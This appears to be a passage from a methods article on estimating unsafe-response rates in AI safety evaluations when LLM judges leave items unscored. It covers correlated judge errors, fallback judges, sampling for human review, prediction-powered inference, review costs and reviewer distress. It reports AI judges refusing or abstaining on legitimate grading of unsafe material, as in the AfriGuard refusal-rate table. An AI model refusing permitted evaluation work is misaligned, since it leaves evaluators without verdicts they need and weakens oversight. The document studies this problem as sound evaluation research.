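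Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is the source of a finding that Bellibatlu and colleagues cite in *JudgeSense*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they carry as much independent information as

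$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

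That task was unrelated to safety, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem on a safety dataset in which judges choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet on 300 pairs they were worth only 1.37 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Expanding the panel to eleven, with other frontier models and five small open-weight ones, raised its worth to 3.11 independent judges and the majority vote's accuracy to 71%. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of judges doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

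A panel of judges sometimes outperforms its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still outperformed every individual judge. Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging across different models consistently beat averaging several runs of one model, and that Anthropic's models gave very similar judgements. If an evaluator's first judge is a Claude model, a second Claude model may therefore restore coverage but do little to catch the first one's mistakes.

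### Approved access with different filters

A provider could also let a vetted evaluator use the same judge with looser filters. In the example, this might recover most of the 45 blocked items without a second judge, so the verdicts would stay comparable across severity levels. It would not help with the 6 items that the judge itself refused if those refusals come from training. There appear to be no published measurements of how many verdicts such access restores. The evaluator would also need an agreement with the provider, which is awkward if the provider developed the model under test.

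### Telling a judge's errors apart from severity

Every remedy that adds a second judge has the same measurement problem. If the second judge scores only the hardest items, a reader can't tell whether a higher unsafe rate on those items comes from the model under test or from the judge. Suppose a model is unsafe on 10% of items at every severity level, and the first judge makes no mistakes. With the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured, YuFeng-XGuard would report about 17.5% of items at the top level as unsafe, and WildGuard would report about 5%. The choice of second judge would therefore determine whether the model appeared to get much worse or much better as severity rises.

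The overall result also changes. The next table applies the rates from Yang and colleagues' disguised Chinese prompts to the example's 60 unscored responses, 18 of which are unsafe.

| Fallback judge | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Flagged among the 60 | Overall unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 5 | 3.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 17 | 4.8% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 37 | 6.8% |

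The true unsafe rate is 4.9%. YuFeng-XGuard's estimate is close partly by luck, because the about 5 safe responses it wrongly flags offset most of the about 7 unsafe ones it misses. The second model in the example has an unsafe rate of 4.0%, so the choice of fallback judge alone could decide which model looks safer. An evaluator should name the fallback judge before the run.

The evaluator can separate the two effects by running both judges on the same human-labelled set that has enough safe and unsafe responses at each severity level. Here is an invented set of 200 items.

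| Human label | First judge: unsafe / safe / no verdict | Fallback judge: unsafe / safe |
|---|---|---|
| Lower severity, 50 unsafe | 48 / 2 / 0 | 43 / 7 |
| Lower severity, 50 safe | 1 / 49 / 0 | 4 / 46 |
| Highest severity, 50 unsafe | 9 / 0 / 41 | 32 / 18 |
| Highest severity, 50 safe | 0 / 23 / 27 | 6 / 44 |

At the top level, the first judge gave no verdict on 41 of the 50 unsafe responses and 27 of the 50 safe ones, so excluding unscored items leaves out more unsafe responses than safe ones. The fallback judge caught 86% of unsafe responses at the lower level but only 64% at the top, where it also flagged 12% of safe responses as unsafe. An evaluator who had tested the fallback judge only on easier items would have overestimated its reliability at the top level.

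These rates can correct the fallback's count. Let $r$ be the share of unsafe responses it catches, $f$ the share of safe responses it flags, and $q$ the share it flags among the unscored items. Since $q = rU + f(1-U)$, the unsafe rate among those items is

$$U=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

If the fallback flags 17 of the 60, the estimate is (0.283 − 0.12)/(0.64 − 0.12), or 31%, which is about 19 unsafe responses. The approximate 95% range is 5 to 33, allowing for chance variation in the labelled set and in the 60 verdicts. This puts the overall unsafe rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%, compared with worst-case bounds of 3.1% to 9.1%. The fallback roughly halves the uncertainty but does not settle how the model ranks against the second model.

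The correction assumes that the fallback errs as often on the unscored items as on the labelled ones, so the labelled set should include plenty of items that the first judge couldn't score. The evaluator should report how many verdicts each judge gave at each severity level, and list each judge's unsafe count separately. If the fallback is a cheap local model, the evaluator can also run it on all 1,000 items and publish a second result in which one judge scored every severity level.

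### When is a fallback verdict better than a gap?

When a network failure leaves a verdict missing, rerunning the same judge is nearly always an improvement. A different judge's verdict is worth having if human labels show that it separates safe from unsafe responses at that severity level. This separation is measured by $r-f$, the denominator of the correction. When $r-f$ is 0.52, one extra flagged item moves the estimate by about two items. A judge that is right 55% of the time on a balanced set has an $r-f$ of 0.10, so one extra flag moves the estimate by ten items. With 60 items, the resulting range would be no narrower than the worst-case bounds. The evaluator should then leave the items unscored, because filling them in would raise coverage to 100% without adding usable information.

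A weak fallback judge can still help find problems. If it flags a response and a person confirms that the response is unsafe, the lower bound rises by one item, however poor the judge is on average. Its "safe" verdicts also need a person's confirmation before they can lower the upper bound.

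## Which items should people review, and how are their verdicts combined with the judge's?

People can review items that no automated judge will score, but there are rarely enough reviewers for all of them. How an evaluator chooses items for review determines what the human verdicts can show. In the running example, the judge scored 940 of 1,000 responses and found 31 unsafe. The 60 unscored responses are all among the 100 most severe.

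| Items reviewed | Verdicts needed in the example | What the review estimates | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unscored item | 60 | The exact number of unsafe responses among them | Whether the judge's 940 verdicts are right |
| Every highest-severity item | 100 | The exact unsafe rate at that level, free of the judge's errors | Any unscored items and wrong verdicts at lower levels |
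| A random sample of the unscored | 20, say | The unsafe rate among them, with a known margin of error | Which of the other 40 responses are unsafe |
| A random sample weighted towards severity | Any number | The same rate, with more precision at the top | Rates at lower levels, which become less precise |
| Items on which the judge is unsure | Depends on the judge | How often the judge is wrong when unsure | Confident mistakes, and items the judge never saw |
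| Items that look interesting | Any number | A minimum count of unsafe responses | The rate |

"Exact" here assumes that the reviewers are right. With only 60 unscored items, reviewing all of them is the obvious choice if the reviewers have time. Sampling is more useful in large evaluations, because its precision depends mainly on how many unscored items people review, not on what share of them they review. If 6,000 of a test's 100,000 items were unscored and 30% of those responses were unsafe, reviewing 200 of them at random would give the overall unsafe rate a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

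A random sample is a poor way to find one exceptional failure. If a single response among the 60 contains a working recipe for a weapon, a random sample of 20 will miss it two times in three. An evaluator who needs to find such a response has to read all 60 or search for it deliberately.

### Why hand-picked items cannot give a rate

Suppose reviewers skim the 60 responses, choose the 20 that look most alarming, and find 15 of the 18 unsafe ones. Applying the sample's 75% unsafe rate to all 60 responses would give 45 unsafe responses, two and a half times the true number. If they chose the 20 shortest responses instead and found 2 unsafe, the same calculation would give 6. Neither estimate can be corrected, because nobody knows how likely each response was to be chosen.

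Survey organisations have the same problem when staff decide which nonrespondents to follow up. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, warn that analysts may concentrate on "quick wins", people who resemble those who have already responded. In a safety evaluation, reviewers might start with the easiest responses to judge, which could well be the plain refusals.

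Hand-picked verdicts still narrow the worst-case bounds. With 15 responses confirmed unsafe and 5 confirmed safe, the overall rate must be between 4.6% and 8.6%, no matter how the reviewers chose those 20 responses.

Evaluators can also combine a targeted search with a random sample. For example, reviewers first pick 10 alarming responses from a set of 60 and find that 8 are unsafe. They then draw 10 at random from the remaining 50 and find that 2 are unsafe, so they estimate that 10 of those 50 are unsafe, or 18 of all 60. This estimate is unbiased because it uses only the random sample to estimate the number of unsafe responses among the 50. It is slightly less precise than an estimate from a random sample of 20, with a standard error of about 6 responses instead of 5, but the reviewers find 10 unsafe responses instead of about 6.

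### Following up a random sample

The method for combining a cheap first attempt with an expensive follow-up dates from 1946. Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in 2004), considered surveys that start with a posted questionnaire and then send interviewers to a random sample of the people who didn't reply. The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey still uses the method. According to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, it tries post and telephone before following up a subsample of the remaining households.

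In an evaluation, the judge's run is the questionnaire and human review is the visit. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the scored and unscored shares of the test set, $\bar y_1$ the unsafe rate among scored items, and $\bar y_2'$ the unsafe rate among the unscored items that people reviewed. The estimate of the overall rate is

$$\hat T = w_1\bar y_1 + w_2\bar y_2'.$$

In the earlier report table, reviewers found 6 unsafe among 20 unscored responses chosen at random. That is 30%, or an estimated 18 of the 60. The overall estimate is

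$$0.94\times3.3\% + 0.06\times30\% = 4.9\%.$$

The 20 reviewed items represent all 60 unscored items, so each counts three times. A common mistake is to add the 6 unsafe responses to the judge's 31 and divide by the 960 items with a verdict. The result, 3.9%, still gives the unscored group too little weight because each reviewed item counts only once.

*Subsampling rules for item non response of an estimator* gives the variance when the evaluator follows up one in every $K$ of the missing cases:

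$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat T)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{W_2(K-1)\sigma_2^2}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of items in the test, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome across all items, $\sigma_2^2$ is its variance among items of the kind the judge doesn't score, and $W_2$ is the share of such items. The first term is the sampling error that would remain if people reviewed everything. The second is the error added by reviewing only some of the unscored items, and it disappears when $K=1$.

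If the evaluator cares only about these 1,000 items, only the second term applies. With $K=3$ and $\sigma_2^2=0.3\times0.7$, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. At the highest severity level, the estimate is 22%, with a standard error of 5 points. If the 1,000 items represent a wider set of requests, the first term also applies and raises the overall standard error to about 0.8 points.

With samples this small, an exact calculation is safer than doubling the standard error. If 6 of the 20 reviewed items are unsafe, the exact 95% interval for the number unsafe among all 60 is 9 to 30. That puts the overall rate between 4.0% and 6.1%, and the rate at the top level between 13% and 34%. The overall range is narrower than the worst-case bounds after the same review (3.7% to 7.7%) because random sampling makes extreme outcomes among the 40 unreviewed items very unlikely.

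These 20 verdicts also do slightly better than the fallback judge in the earlier example, whose estimate, even after correction with human labels, was that between 5 and 33 of the 60 responses were unsafe. The low end of the first model's range now equals the second model's unsafe rate of 4.0%. The second model is therefore probably safer on these 1,000 requests, but the difference is too small to conclude that it would be safer on others.

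### Keeping the follow-up sample random

The calculation depends on people judging all 20 sampled items. If reviewers skip three items because the material is too technical, those three still have no verdict, and they are probably not typical of the sample.

Rerunning the judge after the evaluator draws the sample can also cause problems, because the judge may return verdicts on some of the 40 unsampled items. Adding these verdicts to the scored results would introduce bias, since the sampled items already represent the unsampled ones. Thompson and colleagues describe the same dilemma with businesses that reply late to surveys. An unbiased procedure would leave the late replies out, but survey managers strongly dislike doing that. The Census Bureau therefore includes them, accepts some bias and keeps such cases rare by drawing its subsample late. Evaluators can avoid the problem by finishing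 all retries before they draw the sample.

They should also decide on a sampling rule before the run, when they don't yet know how many verdicts will be missing. If they always review one in three unscored items, the error grows with the number of unscored items. With 200 unscored items instead of 60, reviewers would judge 67 and the second variance term would contribute 0.9 points of standard error instead of 0.5. A rule that Srinath proposed in 1971 keeps this contribution constant by raising the proportion reviewed as the number of unscored items grows. If it were set to require 20 reviews for 60 unscored items, it would require 125 for 200, compared with 67 under the one-in-three rule.

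### Dividing a fixed budget across severity levels

In most evaluations, unscored items will occur at several severity levels. In a larger test, for example, the judge might give no verdict on 200 lower-severity items, 100 of medium severity and 60 of the highest severity. The evaluator has capacity for 60 reviews and expects about 2%, 10% and 30% of these items, respectively, to be unsafe.

The simplest plan gives each level the same proportion of reviews, or 33, 17 and 10. But a level where nearly every response is safe needs fewer reviews than one with a mixture. A standard result in survey sampling is that the total has the smallest error when the number of reviews at level $s$ is proportional to

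$$v_s M_s\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)},$$

where $M_s$ is the number of unscored items at that level, $p_s$ is their expected unsafe rate and $v_s$ is the weight of each item in the final score. With equal weights, the three products are 28, 30 and 27, so each level should get about 20 reviews. If each highest-severity item counts ten times as much as the others, the best division is roughly 5, 5 and 50.

| Reviews at lower, medium and highest severity | Error in the total number unsafe | Error at the highest level | Error in the total, top items weighted tenfold |
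|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 17, 10 | 11 | 8 | 80 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 10 | 5 | 51 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 18 | 2 | 24 |
| 0, 0, 60 | No estimate | 0 | No estimate |

The errors are standard errors, measured in unsafe responses for the first two columns and in weighted points for the last. The expected total is 32 unsafe responses, or 194 weighted points. Reviewing only items at the top level settles that level but gives no information about the other 300 items.

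Even the third plan is risky if the evaluator relies on the usual formulas. If the true unsafe rate at a level is 2%, five reviews will find nothing unsafe about 90% of the time, and the estimated standard error for that level will then be zero. Yet five safe responses are still compatible with an unsafe rate as high as 45%.

The Census Bureau's practice resembles a compromise between these plans. A few large businesses account for most of an industry's total, so the Bureau's staff follow up with all of the large ones and a sample of the small ones. An evaluator could similarly review every unscored item at the highest level and sample the rest, as long as the sample at each lower level is large enough to be useful.

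Nobody knows the unsafe rates in advance, so sampling some groups of items more heavily than others is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested several ways of using a limited number of human labels. They took datasets that people had already labelled in full, revealed only the labels each method selected, and measured how far its estimate was from the full result. As a starting point, they recommend grouping items by the judge's score, sampling the same proportion from each group and averaging the human labels. Unequal sampling sometimes did much better, but it increased the error when the judge was confident about items on which human verdicts varied.

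They also tried using a first batch of human labels to decide how to allocate the rest. On a dataset of 19 question-answering systems, a cautious version of this method produced lower error than allocation based on the judge's scores alone for 17 of them. However, the reported 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, and the method helped in just one of eight configurations on other datasets. An evaluator with only 60 reviews can set aside few of them for a trial batch.

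Liu and colleagues had an automatic score for every item, but unscored items have none. Evaluators can instead group them by severity label or by the verdicts of a fallback judge, even one too weak to trust. In the earlier example, the fallback flagged 17 of the 60 responses, about 12 of them correctly. Sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately, in proportion to their numbers, would reduce the standard error from about 5.1 unsafe responses to 4.2. The fallback's mistakes can't bias the estimate because it uses only human verdicts.

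### Letting the judge decide what to pass on

Another approach is to accept the judge's verdict when it is confident and send everything else to people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, called this selective evaluation and showed how to give it a statistical guarantee. The judge returns a verdict $f(x)$ on an item $x$ along with a confidence $c(x)$, and the evaluator accepts the verdict only if $c(x)$ is at least some threshold $\lambda$. The aim is to choose $\lambda$ so that

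$$P\big(f(x)=y_{\text{human}} \mid c(x)\ge\lambda\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreements with people that the evaluator will tolerate.

To set the threshold, people first label a calibration set, a random sample of similar items. The evaluator starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that allows for chance. The evaluator then loosens the threshold step by step, stopping before the limit exceeds the tolerance, $\alpha$. With a tolerance of 10% and a 10% chance of error in the procedure itself, 5 disagreements among 100 accepted verdicts would pass because the upper limit is 9.1%, but 6 would fail.

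The method works with any measure of confidence, but a poor one leads to many abstentions. Judges tend to be overconfident when asked directly to state their confidence. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with a few sample labels from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each verdict. For GPT-4, this halved the gap between stated confidence and actual agreement. They also arranged three judges in order of cost, so that an item reached GPT-4 only if the two cheaper models had low confidence.

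The main tests were about which of two summaries or chatbot answers people preferred. Jung and colleagues repeated each test over 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 human-labelled items for calibration.

| Task | Target agreement with people | Share of items that got a verdict | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

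The method was designed to meet its target in at least 90% of runs, and it did. Using GPT-4's own confidence without adjustment gave verdicts on 89.6% of the summaries but met the target in only 42% of runs. The guarantee would require people to judge over a third of the items in either task. Those items are also harder for people, who agreed with the majority label 81.5% of the time on items the judges left unscored and 90.2% of the time on the rest.

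*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026) extends this approach to factual questions and adds a second threshold for verdicts the judge reaches after a web search. Across 32 combinations of judge, model under test and dataset, the average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the chosen tolerance. On one dataset, with a 20% tolerance, web search raised one judge's coverage from 7% to 82%.

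Coverage was much lower at a stricter tolerance of 5%. No judge returned verdicts on more than 21% of the items in any dataset, or on more than 1% in one of them. A safety evaluator who wanted few wrong verdicts might have to send nearly everything to people. The experiments don't show how well that would work, because the researchers excluded the items without verdicts instead of having people review them. Even the calibration labels came from comparing answers with a reference, and another AI model did most of the comparing.

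The proof in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main procedure searches for the pair with the best coverage on the calibration data. The paper also reports a more conservative version that corrects for this search.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only accepted verdicts, so the 60 unscored items in the running example could have any unsafe rate, however well the judge does on the other 940. Filter blocks complicate this further because the judge never produces a confidence for the blocked items.

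The guarantee is also an average over all accepted items. With 940 accepted verdicts, a 5% tolerance allows 47 wrong ones. The judge could get all 40 of its highest-severity verdicts wrong and stay within that tolerance. An evaluator who needs reliable verdicts at that level has to calibrate a separate threshold for it, with enough human labels from that level.

Agreement is a weak target when unsafe responses are rare. If the 31 unsafe verdicts in the example are correct and no other scored responses are unsafe, a judge that called every response safe would disagree with people on only 3.3% of scored items. It would meet the 5% tolerance while missing every unsafe response. The evaluator should therefore set a separate limit on the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses.

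Finally, the calibration items have to resemble the items in the evaluation. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some models and evaluated others, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs. But *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* calls for recalibration whenever the task, the judge or the model under test changes. Neither study tested calibration on mild requests followed by evaluation on dangerous ones, which is what happens if people label only the mild requests in a safety test.

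### Why some scored items need human checks too

The estimate of 4.9% relies on the judge's 940 verdicts being correct. The judge called 909 of the 940 responses safe. If 2% of those 909 verdicts are wrong, another 18 responses are unsafe, as many as in the whole unscored group.

Judges can easily be wrong that often. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. That task is a matter of taste, so agreement on safety could be higher. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows with simulations that high agreement isn't enough either. In one case with yes-or-no verdicts, a judge whose agreement with people would usually count as "almost perfect" still produced false findings in about 37% of comparisons, instead of the intended 5%. This can happen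 when a judge's few errors all favour the same model.

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine many judge verdicts with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average and subtract its average error on a random sample that people have also labelled:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-y_j).$$

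Here $f$ is the judge's verdict and $y$ is the human verdict, each 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. $N$ is the number of items with a judge verdict, and $n$ is the number that people labelled.

Suppose people check 100 of the 940 scored responses at random. They find two unsafe responses that the judge called safe, and one safe response that it called unsafe. The judge's average error is $(1-2)/100$, or −1 point, so the corrected rate for scored items is 3.3% + 1% = 4.3%. Adding the follow-up of the unscored items gives

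$$0.94\times4.3\%+0.06\times30\%=5.8\%.$$

The standard error is now about 1.6 points, three times what it was when we assumed the judge's verdicts were correct, and most of it comes from the scored items. People would have to check about 380 of the 909 "safe" verdicts to estimate a 2% rate of missed unsafe responses as precisely as 20 reviews did for the unscored group. Reviewing unscored items is therefore more useful when people can review only a few items, but the evaluator should then state that the result assumes the judge's verdicts are correct.

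Angelopoulos and colleagues tried their method on data from several sciences. Testing whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with an image classifier and 449 without it. In every application, treating the models' predictions as correct gave an interval that missed the true value.

The gain depends on how closely the judge follows human verdicts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, $n$ human labels are worth about

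$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

labels without a judge. For the 100 labels above, that is 156 if $\rho^2$ is 0.4 and 122 if it is 0.2. Arawjo recommends a judge with $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 not worth using. He also advises at least 30 human labels for each condition, with 15 as the minimum. None of these labels should have helped to tune the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is on new items.

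A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) sets how much weight to give the judge, so a poor judge has little influence. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) calculates a separate correction for each group of items. This suits safety tests in which the judge is reliable on mild requests but unreliable on severe ones.

The method requires a prediction for every item, and unscored items have none. The evaluator can treat them as a separate group and use only human verdicts there, as in the calculation above, or use a fallback judge's verdicts as the predictions. With the fallback from the earlier example and the best choice of weight, the standard error for the 60 items would be about 4.2 responses, which is no better than using the fallback's flags to form groups for sampling. In real data, Liu and colleagues similarly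 found that once they had sorted items into ten groups by the judge's score, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of these methods to AI evaluation assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, so reviewers can't choose the next item based on what they have just found. Newer versions let the evaluator concentrate on items where the judge is unsure, provided that confident verdicts also have some chance of selection. If an uncertain item has a 50% chance of review and a confident one has a 5% chance, each reviewed uncertain item counts twice and each reviewed confident one counts 20 times. One mistaken confident verdict can then change the result a lot. Liu and colleagues tested a method of this kind on the 19 question-answering systems, and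 it did better than their simple grouped sample on only four.

### When people cannot review the most severe items

An evaluator may be unable to show reviewers the most dangerous material, for legal or security reasons or to protect the reviewers. The human sample then contains no highest-severity items. Prediction-powered inference can correct for a sample with too few of these items by weighting each one by their share of the test divided by their share of the sample. If they make up 10% of the test and 2% of the sample, each counts five times. If the sample contains none, this correction is impossible because the weight would require dividing by zero.

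The formal condition, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, is that the distribution of the labelled items must "dominate" that of the target, meaning that every kind of item in the target has some chance of being labelled. Fisch and colleagues likewise require every group to receive some of the human labels. More labels on less severe requests can't replace missing labels on the most severe ones, because they carry no information about how the judge errs, or how the model behaves, on the most severe requests.

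The evaluator can then estimate the rate for the other 900 items, but has only worst-case bounds for the highest severity level. These run from 4% to 64% if the judge's 40 verdicts there are correct, and from 0% to 100% if nobody can check them. If a few reviewers with the right clearance judged 10 of the 60 unscored responses, chosen at random, and found 3 unsafe, the 4–64% bounds would narrow to a 95% range of about 9–41%, again assuming that the judge's verdicts are correct.

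## What does human review cost, and how reliable is it?

Human reviewers could judge all 60 unscored responses in the running example for a few thousand dollars. The cost rises steeply if the items require scarce expertise or are long agent transcripts. Even a full review leaves some uncertainty, because reviewers disagree about which responses are unsafe.

### A cost formula

Most of the cost is reviewers' time. Suppose $k$ people each spend $t$ minutes on each of $n$ items at an hourly rate $w$, and a share $a$ of the items goes to one more reviewer to settle a disagreement. The total cost is

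$$n(k+a)\frac{t}{60}\,w+mhw+F+dL.$$

The second term is the cost of training $m$ people for $h$ hours each. $F$ is the fixed cost of secure handling and support for reviewers, and the last term is the cost of delaying a release by $d$ days at $L$ per day.

For example, if two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on an item at $100 an hour, the review costs $50 per item, excluding other costs. Reviewing a sample of 20 would then cost $1,000, all 60 unscored items $3,000, and all 1,000 items in the test $50,000.

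Training takes up a larger share of the budget in a small review than in a large one. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute training session before they rated chatbot responses. The annotators in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained for two hours. Disagreements also add to the cost if a third person reviews them. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators disagreed on 14.5% of 27,819 labels. Adding two hours of training for three people and a third opinion on 14.5% of items brings the three budgets to about $1,700, $3,800 and $54,000. Training was the largest single cost in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which had people write video captions.

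Two reviewers working in parallel would each need 15 hours, or about two working days, to review the 60 items. Reviewing all 1,000 items would take them more than six weeks. Recruiting suitable people may take longer than either review.

### What published reviews cost

Ordinary safety labelling costs much less than in the illustration. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, annotators took about 2.5 minutes for a single exchange and 6 minutes for a longer conversation, and earned $5 to $15 an hour. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) paid student annotators $18 an hour. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, paid $12 but used ten annotators per item.

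Expert work takes longer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes to answer each question. Answering isn't the same as grading, but the time allowed suggests that 15 minutes is a low estimate for grading a technical response. *ABC-Bench* (2026) paid biologists, who were also solving tasks and not grading, $200 for each task they finished within the five-hour limit, or at least $40 an hour.

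Agent transcripts are the most expensive to review. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the labelling costs of earlier datasets. In one, the first annotator spent 35 minutes on a transcript and four others spent 20 minutes each checking it. That is 115 minutes in total, or $38 at $20 an hour. Another dataset took about 27.5 minutes per transcript.

The next table uses these times and rates in the formula's first term. Every row except the illustrative budget combines figures from different studies, and the expert rows still use the assumed rate of $100 an hour.

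| Kind of review | Time per item | Hourly rate | 60 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses, two students | 2 × 2.5 minutes | $18 | $90 | $1,500 |
| Short responses, ten lay reviewers | 10 × 2.5 minutes | $12 | $300 | $5,000 |
| Illustrative budget | 2 × 15 minutes | $100 | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| Technical responses, three experts | 3 × 30 minutes | $100 | $9,000 | $150,000 |
| Agent transcripts, five experts | 115 minutes in total | $100 | $11,500 | $192,000 |

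The unscored items in the example are all among the most severe, so the lower rows are the better guide.

### Why the most severe items cost more

Few people can tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work. *ABC-Bench* required a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology or cloning, and two years of Python programming. A review may also need more than one kind of expert. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Technical experts scored the science in each plan, and a separate group of operational experts estimated whether security forces would stop it.

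Dangerous text also needs secure storage and controlled access. *FUSE* (2026), a test of chemical, biological and cyber risks, releases its raw responses only to vetted people and removes usable details from published transcripts. An evaluator who does the same can't send items to an ordinary labelling platform. The law restricts some material further, however much an evaluator is willing to pay reviewers. Many countries make it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material, and only people with the right clearance may read classified details of nuclear weapons.

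An AI model can do some of the reading when transcripts are long. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analysed 1,794 runs by coding agents, totalling more than 63,000 steps, and its researchers judged fully manual annotation too expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and supporting evidence, then two people read each complete transcript and decided on the labels. This works less well for items that a judge has refused, since the drafting model may refuse them too. Reviewers who see the same draft may also repeat the same mistake.

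### Harm to reviewers

The best evidence on how review affects reviewers' mental health comes from content moderators, who review harmful posts for online platforms. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly.

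The survey had no comparison group and took place at one point in time, so it can't show how much of the distress the work caused. Half of those who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. But an earlier survey found the same link with daily exposure.

People who test AI models describe similar strain. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful output, said that employers rarely acknowledged the psychological toll. The toll was worst for those who handled images and video. Automating the attacks doesn't remove the exposure if people still read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that the researchers read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing the results of their automated attacks.

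*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that there is little research on how this risk changes with the severity of the content. An item's severity may differ from how much it upsets a reader. A dry recipe for a nerve agent could kill many people but upset a chemist less than a graphic story of abuse. Evaluators should therefore rate distress separately from severity and use the distress rating to decide who reviews each item.

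Evidence for specific protections is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Those who worried about the services' confidentiality were worse off on every measure. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools that platforms offer, blurring images and removing their colour, neither of which helps with text. Across two online experiments with 309 and 365 people, neither tool reduced anxiety, negative mood or intrusive memories, whether the researchers assigned it or participants chose it. Most participants had never worked as moderators and saw only 32 images, so the experiments provide little evidence about long-term effects.

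There is better evidence for exposing reviewers to dangerous material less often, though it is only correlational. If each reviewer reads such material for no more than two hours a day, the 60 items take eight working days instead of two.

### AfriGuard's trade-off

*AfriGuard* used AI to reduce people's exposure to harmful content. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, then two safe and two unsafe requests for each. Three native speakers still had to label each request. The labellers received safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support, but the paper did not measure whether these helped.

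The researchers also wanted an AI judge to grade other models' responses. In a preliminary trial of three candidate judges, they retried each blocked judgement up to three times so that temporary interface errors would not count. The table shows how often each judge still failed to return a verdict.

| Judge | Safe requests, English | Unsafe requests, English | Safe requests, African languages | Unsafe requests, African languages |
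|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

These figures are some of the most direct evidence that judges abstain more on dangerous material. The safe and unsafe requests came from the same scenarios, so a difference in topic is unlikely to explain the gap. But requests were labeled only as safe or unsafe, so the trial can't show whether abstentions keep rising as unsafe requests become more dangerous. The share of unsafe requests that Gemini left unscored was also seven times as large in African languages as in English.

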